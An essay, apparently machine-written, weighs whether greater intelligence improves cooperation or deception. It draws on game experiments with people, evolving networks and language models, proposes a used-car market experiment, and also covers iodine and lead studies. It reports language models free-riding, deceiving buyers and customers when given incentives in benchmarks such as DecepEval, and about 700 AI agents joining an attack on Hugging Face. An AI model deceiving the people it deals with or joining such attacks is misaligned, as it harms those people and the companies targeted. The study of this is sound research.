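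Personality had a different effect from intelligence. Groups of agreeable people, who scored high on traits such as trust and altruism, cooperated about 10 per cent more than less agreeable groups in the first round, but most of that lead disappeared with experience. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk being the only ones to cooperate. So the most cooperative society in these experiments was not necessarily the best one, if "best" means that its members had good character.

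The experiment also gives a reason to doubt Goetz's comparison of intelligence to pollution. Proto and colleagues used the players' strategies to estimate what different kinds of player could expect to earn once the two groups had equal experience. A player using the best available strategy would earn 42.4 points a round among high scorers and 36.8 among low scorers. The difference of almost 6 points comes entirely from the other players. A constant defector would earn about the same in either group, 30.8 points among high scorers and 30.0 among low scorers, so the high scorers were good partners for people who cooperated but were not easy to exploit themselves.

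Mixing high and low scorers also worked fairly well. Cooperation was about 14 per cent lower in sessions with only low scorers than in mixed sessions, while sessions with only high scorers did not differ significantly from mixed ones. The two groups' earnings converged in the mixed sessions, so it is unlikely that the high scorers were taking advantage of the low scorers.

This may depend on players not knowing how intelligent their partners are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned each other's intelligence scores, even though neither player had deceived the other. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners had scored lower.

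All these players were people of roughly similar age and education, and the games had simple rules and small prizes. Within those limits, the evidence is fairly strong that intelligence can help people cooperate. This effect has little to do with catching liars, since players could see every move their partners made.

### Evolving networks

A simulation by McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), reported in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, points the other way. Small artificial neural networks evolved while playing repeated games against each other. McNally and colleagues measured a network's intelligence by its number of neurons, up to 20. Some neurons performed calculations, and others stored memories of earlier rounds. Each extra neuron lowered the network's chance of leaving offspring, a penalty comparable to the energy a large brain uses.

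Each population had 50 networks, and every network played every other. Those that earned more tended to leave more offspring, with random changes to the number of neurons and the connections between them. McNally and colleagues ran ten populations for 50,000 generations in the prisoner's dilemma, and ten more in the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are on a road blocked by snow. Each would prefer that the other dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

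In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more neurons tended to cooperate less, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.009. More intelligent populations also varied more in how much they cooperated in both games, and they reached higher maximum levels of cooperation than simpler populations.

The variation came from a cycle. When few networks cooperated, a network that could remember how a partner had behaved did well by cooperating only with cooperators, so intelligence and cooperation both spread. Once most of the population cooperated, a simple network that always cooperated did about as well and avoided the penalty for extra neurons. Simple cooperators then became common, and defectors exploited them. The simulation also included some deception, because some of the cleverer networks cooperated at first and then switched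 to defection.

Because of this cycle, the negative correlation doesn't show that adding neurons to a population makes it cooperate less. If very cooperative populations lost neurons they no longer needed, cooperation and intelligence would be negatively correlated even though intelligent strategies had created the cooperation.

Goetz drew his conclusion about pollution from this simulation, and he thinks the case is stronger than McNally and colleagues report. He argues in *Intelligence as a bad* that their graph shows cooperation falling on average in both games. He attributes the discrepancy to the rank correlation, which reflects the order of the results but not the size of the differences between them. Suppose that at six rising levels of intelligence the cooperation rates are 60, 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 per cent. The rank correlation is positive, at 0.14, because four of the five steps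 are upward, even though cooperation has almost halved overall.

Goetz is right that a rank correlation can mislead in this way, and 0.009 is too close to zero to be good evidence of a rise. But McNally and colleagues say the same graph shows a slight rise in average cooperation in the snowdrift game. Even if Goetz reads it correctly, a fall at low levels of intelligence followed by a small, steady rise would not support a general rule that more intelligence means less cooperation.

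He also suggests that human intelligence may have stopped rising at the point where more would harm society. A commenter replied that most biologists think the good of a society has little or no influence on evolution. If so, natural selection could stop raising intelligence well below or well above the level that is best for society, and we can infer little from people's current level about whether more would do harm.

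### Inventions

A more basic reply in the same discussion is that the simulated games leave out inventions and discoveries, which the commenter thinks are the main way intelligence has benefited society. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators always earned 6 points each, however clever the networks became. The commenter suggests a version in which past cooperation raises the payoff from future cooperation. That would be closer to a society where people build on what earlier generations learned.

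The used-car model shows how much this omission can matter. At its original stakes, a buyer who judges 69 per cent of cars correctly gains 0.19 per car on average. Perfect judgement would raise his gain to only 0.50, because he would still have to refuse the half of the cars that are failing. If gearboxes never failed, he would gain 1 per car, the full value of a sound car, even if he couldn't tell one gearbox from another.

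Inventions benefit many people who didn't pay for them. Another commenter says that everyone free-rides on Pasteur, Newton and other past scientists and engineers. Suppose an engineer spends $50,000 designing the gearbox, which saves 10,000 drivers $600 each. She charges $100 for the design and sells it to 2,000 of them before competitors copy it. She profits by $150,000, and the drivers gain a total of $5.8 million. Unlike pollution, which harms other people, her intelligence produces benefits that go mostly to them.

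This kind of free-riding is less harmful than drawing too much from a shared well, because one driver can use a design without leaving less of it for the next. But it can still prevent inventions. If competitors had copied the gearbox after 400 sales, the engineer would have lost $10,000. If she had expected this, she would probably not have designed it, and the drivers would have missed out on $6 million in savings. Greater intelligence makes more inventions possible, but patents, prizes and public funding help determine how many people develop.

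An invention can also harm people who had no part in it. One commenter gives the example of Tokugawa Japan, whose values suffered from the Western powers' superior technology. Another argument in the discussion is that if people of present-day intelligence are bound to build an AI that destroys what they value, a slightly less intelligent humanity would be better off because it couldn't build one. Someone replied that higher intelligence might instead improve the chance of building a safe AI. Both arguments depend on premises about AI that the discussion doesn't establish, but they show that the benefits of invention are not guaranteed.

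The case for inventions is therefore a strong objection to the cancelling argument, but it is weaker as an estimate because it does not show how large the net benefit is.

### Language models and shared costs

Early results with AI agents suggested that more capable models would cooperate better. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language models drew on a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises GovSim's finding that smaller models consistently exhausted the resource, despite good intentions.

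Two studies from 2025 complicate that picture. Both compare ordinary language models with reasoning models in common-pot games, which economists call public goods games.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which four players each have 100 points and either contribute all of them or keep them. The pot doubles and is split equally, so a contribution of 100 returns 50 points to each player. The contributor loses 50 points and the group gains 100. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials of a single round.

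| Developer | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

Contributing nothing in a single-round game makes sense for a player whose only goal is to maximise its own points, so Li and Shirado also ran ten-round games with groups of GPT-4o, o1 or both. Groups of four o1 players contributed about 20 per cent of the time throughout. In groups with two of each, o1 contributed somewhat more as the game went on, but GPT-4o contributed much less, and the overall rate settled below 50 per cent. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

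The reasoning model o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish somebody who had harmed a third player. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. However, DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished such players more often than their non-reasoning versions did.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a longer game, with seven copies of a model playing for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the players shared it. Agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without that option. A member of the first group could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

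| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Each of the four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model. In the earlier experiment this game is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens, and Llama was the only model that contributed more. People also punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

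Contributions are a poor guide to welfare in this game. The o3-mini model contributed more when it reasoned for longer, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. The likely reason is that punishment became more common relative to rewards as reasoning effort rose. Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, while each token spent on punishment reduces the total by four, including that token, which cancels the benefit of nearly seven contributed tokens. The size of the drop is uncertain because the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

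### Capability or training

The evidence mostly suggests that reasoning models free-ride because of how developers trained them and how researchers presented the game, so changing either could reverse the effect. If they free-ride because they are more capable, still more capable models might make worse partners.

DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model and is roughly as capable as GPT-4o, but it contributed in only 23 of Li and Shirado's trials, while GPT-4o contributed in 96. Capability can't explain that difference. The same two models contributed almost equally in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, so the setting mattered as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed almost as often with extended thinking as without it. And o3-mini gave more when it reasoned for longer, whereas we would expect it to give less if reasoning itself caused the selfishness.

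Li and Shirado have stronger evidence that reasoning matters. When they had GPT-4o write out steps of reasoning before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer lowered the rate by 58 per cent. The model and its training stayed the same, so something about the deliberation must have changed its choice. But GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps, and in one trial they describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The model may have contributed less because its steps included a selfish goal, rather than because it understood the game better.

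Neither study told the models what to aim for, so each model had to guess whether to maximise its own points or its group's. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out of the instructions, and Li and Shirado told the models that the preferable strategy was uncertain. The models' stated reasons are consistent with different guesses. Groups whose cooperation collapsed appealed to game theory's standard solution 32 percentage points more often than groups whose cooperation grew, and to arguments for cooperating 63 points less often. The standard solution for a player who cares only about its own payoff is to contribute nothing. A model that contributed nothing may simply have been giving the answer it learned from textbook problems.

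Li and Shirado offer a more speculative explanation. They think human feedback during training gives ordinary models a cooperative first reaction, while reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first part seems plausible. The second would need more support, because a method developed for poker can be used without poker's competitive goal.

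Different game rules may also partly explain the contrast with Proto and colleagues' students. The students met the same partner repeatedly and could retaliate against cheating. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents received new labels every round, so they could not build reputations or hold past offences against particular agents. Clever students, too, rarely cooperated when the game was likely to end soon. The contribution rates are a poor guide to current models' behaviour, because the newest models in both studies date from early 2025 and far more capable ones have since appeared.

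### When cooperation harms outsiders

In all these games, cooperation helps the players and affects nobody else. Outside the laboratory, a group can cooperate at other people's expense, as the honest cartel of car dealers did.

An example with two car dealers shows how large the harm can be. Suppose each car costs the dealers $1,000, and every month 100 buyers come to the town. The most each buyer would pay for a car varies evenly from $1,000 to $3,000. If the dealers compete until the price is close to $1,000, everyone buys and the buyers gain about $100,000 in total. If the dealers agree to charge $2,000, only 50 people buy. The dealers then make $50,000 and the buyers gain $25,000, so the town as a whole is about $25,000 worse off each month.

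For the dealers, this agreement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Either dealer could take nearly the whole $50,000 for one month by charging slightly less, but competition would then wipe out his usual $25,000 in every later month. If Proto and colleagues' findings apply here, more intelligent dealers would undercut each other less often, so the intelligence that helped the students earn more would raise prices for buyers.

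AI agents can cooperate against outsiders too, as the teams in Onyame and colleagues' trading experiment did. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation published the next month by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

A free-riding agent can therefore benefit people outside its group. In Li and Shirado's one-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and o1 in 16. If the two dealers let copies of o1 set their prices, the copies might undercut each other in the first month, and the buyers would pay less. But the copies would keep prices high if they planned far enough ahead to recognize that undercutting would end the dealers' profits.

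## Experiments that would decide the question

In all of these games, the agents' goals, their training and the rules affected the outcome, as did their intelligence. A test of the cancelling argument must separate these influences and measure whether judges or deceivers gain more when both become smarter, how often agents deceive when they have the choice, and how total welfare changes. Several experiments measure one of these well, but no published experiment seems to measure all three at several levels of capability.

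### Flaws in existing measures

The rules of a social deduction game strongly affect who wins, so a win rate means little until we know what unskilled players would achieve under the same rules. In Agarwal and colleagues' games of Werewolf, the werewolves won 70 times out of 100, which need not reflect skilful deception. If nobody had any skill, the players exiled someone at random each day, and the seer and the doctor did nothing, two werewolves among eight players would win 77 per cent of games, and one werewolf among eight would win 46 per cent. Removing a werewolf therefore lowers the win rate by 31 points without changing how well anyone lies.

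Scores for deceiving and detecting also tend to have different units. Agarwal and colleagues score deception by how often speakers mislead and detection by how often listeners judge correctly, so a rise in one can't be compared with a rise in the other. Elo ratings have the same problem even though they appear to share a unit, because a point gained as an impostor and a point gained as a crewmate need not affect the game equally. Researchers can avoid the comparison by making both sides smarter at once and checking whether the judges' choices get better or worse.

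Ordering an agent to deceive tests how well it can do so, but not whether it would choose to. *DecepEval* tests that choice. It gives models 1,532 tasks, mostly office work, each in a neutral version and a version that adds a reason to mislead, such as a reward or a weak check. Across nine models, the added reason raised the rate of deception by 42 percentage points on average. In the longest tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived 3 per cent of the time in the neutral version and nearly always when given a reason to mislead, so no single figure describes a model's willingness to deceive. The benchmark doesn't test whether the false claims would have fooled anyone.

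More capable models may also have had different training in honesty. On the long tasks in *DecepEval*, GLM 5.3-Flash deceived in 94 per cent of cases when it had a reason to, and GPT 5.6-Sol in 48 per cent, although their capability scores were similar. Someone comparing models from different companies could easily mistake a difference like that for an effect of capability. Ideally, a researcher would give models of several sizes the same honesty training. An easier method is to vary how long one model reasons, but longer reasoning can also change what a model tries to achieve, as it may have done for GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's experiment.

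### Measuring welfare among agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made more progress on welfare than on the other two measurements. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where AI agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other agents represent the businesses. A customer who gets everything on the order gains the order's value minus the price, and one who gets the wrong order loses the price. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains and losses and compare the total with the best possible total, and with what customers would get by choosing at random or taking the cheapest suitable menu.

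Such baselines show how good a result is as well as which model did better. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the search tool gave them the three best matches. The baselines also help reveal mistakes unrelated to deception. The agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, so a good business that replied slowly lost the sale. In a test of how well agents judge, that habit would look like a failure to detect deception.

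However, the total leaves out what businesses gain. A lie that only moves money from a buyer to a seller lowers consumer welfare but leaves overall welfare unchanged.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, count both sides. Four experts compete for four customers, each of whom has either a small problem or a big one. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and cures both. A cure is worth $10 to the customer, who can't tell which treatment is necessary. Honest treatment of everyone would produce $24 a round in total. If every customer stayed away, they would have $6.40 between them. We can therefore express any result as a share of the possible gain:

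efficiency = (total income − 6.40) / (24 − 6.40)

Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 play every role in a market of experts and customers. When they told the experts to care only about their own payoff, total income was about $15 a round, an efficiency of 49 per cent. When customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, total income fell to $9.75, or 19 per cent. Those customers earned $55 over 16 rounds and would have had $102 if they had not traded. Nearly all of them were trading from the fourth round onwards, so a count of completed deals would have made the market look healthy.

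With experts who had no stated goal, recognition instead raised efficiency from 47 to 78 per cent. Without recognition, letting customers verify which treatment they had received lowered efficiency from 47 to 9 per cent. Experts could no longer charge for a treatment they hadn't given, but they could still give the wrong one. Customers looked for low prices and didn't work out which treatment each price made more profitable for the expert. Checking a claim evidently helps only if the buyer understands what the check doesn't cover, which is a reason to vary both how well claims can be checked and how capable the buyer is in the same experiment.

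*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets sellers decide whether to lie. Each seller chooses what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Selling a low-quality product creates a total gain of $2. If the seller describes it honestly, seller and buyer get $1 each. If the seller passes it off as high quality, the seller gains $6 and the buyer loses $4. The total is $2 either way, so an experiment that measured only the total from one sale would make the lie look harmless. The harm appears over many rounds, as sellers make fewer good products and buyers stop buying.

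Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, which went to the buyer if the claim proved false. With ratings alone, sellers earned 1,234 in total and buyers 776. Adding deposits raised these totals to 1,625 and 1,485, a combined increase of 55 per cent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, which kept capability fixed and made the effect of the deposits clear, but also means the experiment can't show what smarter agents would do.

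Welfare can also depend on population size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents play games about shared resources and copy strategies that succeed. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in every game and led to poor results, whereas groups of four did better. A test with a handful of agents could therefore overestimate the welfare of a larger society.

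Two further projects show why researchers need to record accuracy and welfare separately. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bargained for people over real belongings and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic secretly varied the model, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 got better results than people with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is evidence about a capability gap, but it doesn't show whether the stronger model created more value or only took a larger share. *LiveMACE* (2026), which has agents trade in live markets, found that profit is a poor guide to skill. In its test of tool use, Grok-4.20 earned the highest return but had the lowest score for using its tools.

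### A market with sixteen pairings

A better experiment could combine these methods in a used-car market with 20 AI sellers and 20 AI buyers. In each round, every seller receives a car that has a 50% chance of being sound, and knows its condition. The seller can pay to repair an unsound car and can describe it however it likes. The price is fixed so sellers can't compete by cutting it. Each buyer talks to one seller, may pay to look at records, and accepts or refuses the car. Both learn the result and remember it.

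The agents come from one family of models, in four sizes with the same honesty training. Every size of buyer meets every size of seller, which makes 16 pairings. The researchers run each pairing with and without a register that sellers can't alter. They also vary the stakes, with the loss from a failing car either equal to the gain from a sound one or three times as large, which brings the total to 64 conditions. They should then repeat the whole experiment with a second family of models, with sellers from one family facing buyers from the other. Otherwise a buyer might do well only because it recognises the habits of a model from its own family.

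The instructions tell each agent to earn as much as it can for its owner and don't mention lying. The agents need a stated goal because otherwise they have to guess what the researchers want. The temptation to lie should come from ordinary payoffs, since heavier pressure can make models refuse the task instead of deceiving. In *DecepEval*, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 59 per cent of tool-use tasks with one reason to mislead but in only 19 per cent of those with four, while its refusals rose from 24 to 57 per cent. The temptation can also be too weak. Han's language models never lied, so a small pilot should confirm that some sellers do.

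The market should last for many rounds, because deception can take time to spread. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes competition between bidding agents as producing deception and then stabilising it. The agents shouldn't know which round is the last. In Lei and colleagues' market with ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the final round, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, the market lasts 20 rounds on average and no seller can plan for the end.

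The main measure of welfare is the combined gain of all 40 agents, minus repair costs and spending on records and conversation. A small fee for each message would ensure that long inspections and elaborate lies reduce the total. The researchers can then express the total as a share of the best possible gain, as in the formula above. They should also record how many owners of failing cars try to sell them as sound and how many repair them, because smarter judging might improve the town mainly by making repair worthwhile.

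### Estimating *a* and *b*

The researchers first calculate d′ for each pairing from the shares of sound and failing cars that buyers accept:

d′ = *z*(share of sound cars accepted) − *z*(share of failing cars accepted)

Here *z* is the inverse of Φ and converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. A buyer who accepts 69 per cent of sound cars and 31 per cent of failing ones has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1. d′ separates a buyer's ability to tell the cars apart from his general caution, while a count of mistakes would mix the two.

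When sellers can choose whether to lie, though, some may admit that their car is failing, which makes the buyer's task easy. A market full of such sellers would have a high d′ even if they could lie very well. Estimating *b* therefore requires a second set of markets, in which every owner of a failing car is instructed to pass it off as sound. These markets measure the ability to deceive, and comparing them with the main markets shows how much willingness to deceive changes the result.

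Suppose that in the second set, doubling capability gives these values, with accuracy in brackets.

| | Seller at starting level | Seller twice as capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer at starting level** | 1.00 (69%) | 0.57 (61%) |
| **Buyer twice as capable** | 1.52 (78%) | 0.87 (67%) |

Doubling the buyer's capability multiplies d′ by 1.52, which is 2^0.6, so *a* is 0.6. Doubling the seller's divides it by 1.74, which is 2^0.8, so *b* is 0.8. When both double, d′ falls to 0.87, or 2^(−0.2), and the exponent is *a* − *b*. With all 16 pairings, the researchers can fit one equation to the whole grid:

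log d′ = log Δ + *a* log *k*ₒ − *b* log *k*_d

Experimenters would use the same capability score for buyers and sellers, and could check whether the exponents stay constant across the range of scores. The equation uses the logarithm of d′, so it fails where buyers do no better than chance and d′ is zero or negative. For those pairings, experimenters would have to compare d′ directly.

The diagonal cells, where buyer and seller are equally capable, test premise 4, while the other cells show the effect of a capability gap. In the example, a researcher who looked only at the top row would report that smarter sellers cheat people, and one who looked only at the left column would report that smarter buyers protect themselves. Both reports would be correct, but they wouldn't show whether the town gains or loses when everybody improves.

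Many existing experiments cover only one row or column. For example, Bansal and colleagues tested several models as buyers against the same scripted tricks, which included fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to choose a particular business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while GPT-4o often sent all its payments to the business using hidden instructions. This is evidence about *a* but not *b*, because the experiment had no smarter seller to write better tricks.

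Testing a wide range of capability matters more than observing a huge number of sales. If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.1 and d′ starts at 1, detecting the effect of one doubling of capability at the usual significance level and power requires about 21,000 independent sales at each of the two levels. A sixteenfold difference in capability would require about 1,100 at each level. Both numbers would be higher in practice because sales in the same market influence each other.

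### What each answer would look like

The predictions below are for markets where owners of failing cars must try to deceive, except in the last column, which covers markets where they can choose whether to.

| If this is true | Both sides smarter | Only buyers smarter | Only sellers smarter | Effect of the register | Total welfare as both become smarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects cancel | Accuracy stays level | Rises | Falls | Same trend with or without it | Level at fixed stakes, or lower if both sides spend more on the contest |
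| Judging gains more | Rises | Rises | Falls | Same trend with or without it | Rises, unless inspection costs more than it saves |
| Deceiving gains more | Falls | Rises | Falls | Same trend with or without it | Falls, and buyers may stop buying |
| Checkability matters more than either | Rises with the register, falls without it | Rises most with the register | Falls most without it | Larger than the effect of any step in capability | Rises with the register, falls without it |

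The welfare predictions assume that sellers remain about equally willing to deceive. If accuracy fell along the diagonal but welfare rose, it would probably be because smarter sellers lied less or repaired more cars.

The columns for a one-sided change look much the same in every row, but they are needed to distinguish two explanations for level accuracy on the diagonal. Either neither side gains anything from intelligence, or both gain a lot and the gains cancel. In the off-diagonal cells, where only one side changes, accuracy shifts only if the second explanation is right.

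A near-zero correlation between intelligence and some measure of a good society is weak evidence that better judgment and better deception cancel out. The same result could occur if neither ability grows with intelligence, if markets respond in opposite directions, if agents never lie, or if the sample is small. With 30 societies and a correlation of 0.02, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.38, so there could still be a considerable effect in either direction.

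To support cancellation, researchers would have to say in advance how small a difference between *a* and *b* they would count as none, such as less than 0.05. The whole confidence interval for the difference would then have to fall within that limit, both with and without the register. They would also need clear evidence that *a* and *b* are each above zero.

### Natural experiments on people

Nobody can assign people a level of intelligence, but changes in schooling, nutrition and pollution have raised or lowered the cognitive ability of whole generations. Researchers can compare later levels of trust, crime or corruption in places where these changes came early and places where they came late.

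The clearest change in ability came from adding iodine to salt, which American companies began doing in 1924. A shortage of iodine in early life impairs the brain. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) compared the performance of military recruits born before and after 1924 in regions with more and less natural iodine. It estimated that the quarter of the population with the worst shortage gained about 15 IQ points. It did not examine whether the recruits' towns became more honest.

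Studies of schooling and lead do measure behaviour. Lochner and Moretti (2004), in *The Effect of Education on Crime*, used changes in American compulsory schooling laws to estimate that an extra year of school lowered a man's chance of being in prison by 0.10 percentage points if he was white and 0.37 if he was black. Aizer and Currie (2019), in *Lead and Juvenile Delinquency*, followed about 120,000 children in Rhode Island. For boys, each extra microgram of lead per decilitre of blood raised the probability of juvenile detention by 27 to 74 per cent, depending on the method.

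These findings are good reasons to keep children in school and away from lead, but they test premise 4 poorly. Lead damages self-control as well as reasoning, and hitting a classmate usually involves no deception. An extra year of school raises wages, which gives people more to lose by going to prison. Adjusting for later income doesn't solve the problem, because intelligence may reduce crime partly by raising income. Crime figures also don't separate the effects of better judgment from those of better deception, since a fall in crime could mean that fewer people tried to cheat, that victims became harder to cheat, or that cheats became harder to catch.

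Surveys of trust and corruption are also weak evidence, since their results can change for reasons other than intelligence. People may trust strangers more because they have moved to a safer street, and officials may take fewer bribes because their salaries have risen.

The timing is also a problem. Iodised salt helped children born after 1924, who then spent decades dealing with older people who had missed the benefit. During those decades, it created a capability gap between generations as well as raising the shared level. A 25-year-old swindler and a 60-year-old customer belong off the diagonal of the grid, where capabilities are unequal.

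A more useful study would compare fraud with crimes that involve little deception, such as car theft, in regions that received iodine early and late. Better self-control and higher incomes should reduce both. If fraud fell by more than theft once most adults had grown up with iodised salt, that would suggest victims had gained more than swindlers, and a smaller fall would suggest the reverse. Researchers would need to measure losses with a survey of victims, because police records miss unreported frauds. Even a survey would miss people who still believe the swindler, and there may be more of them if swindlers have become smarter.
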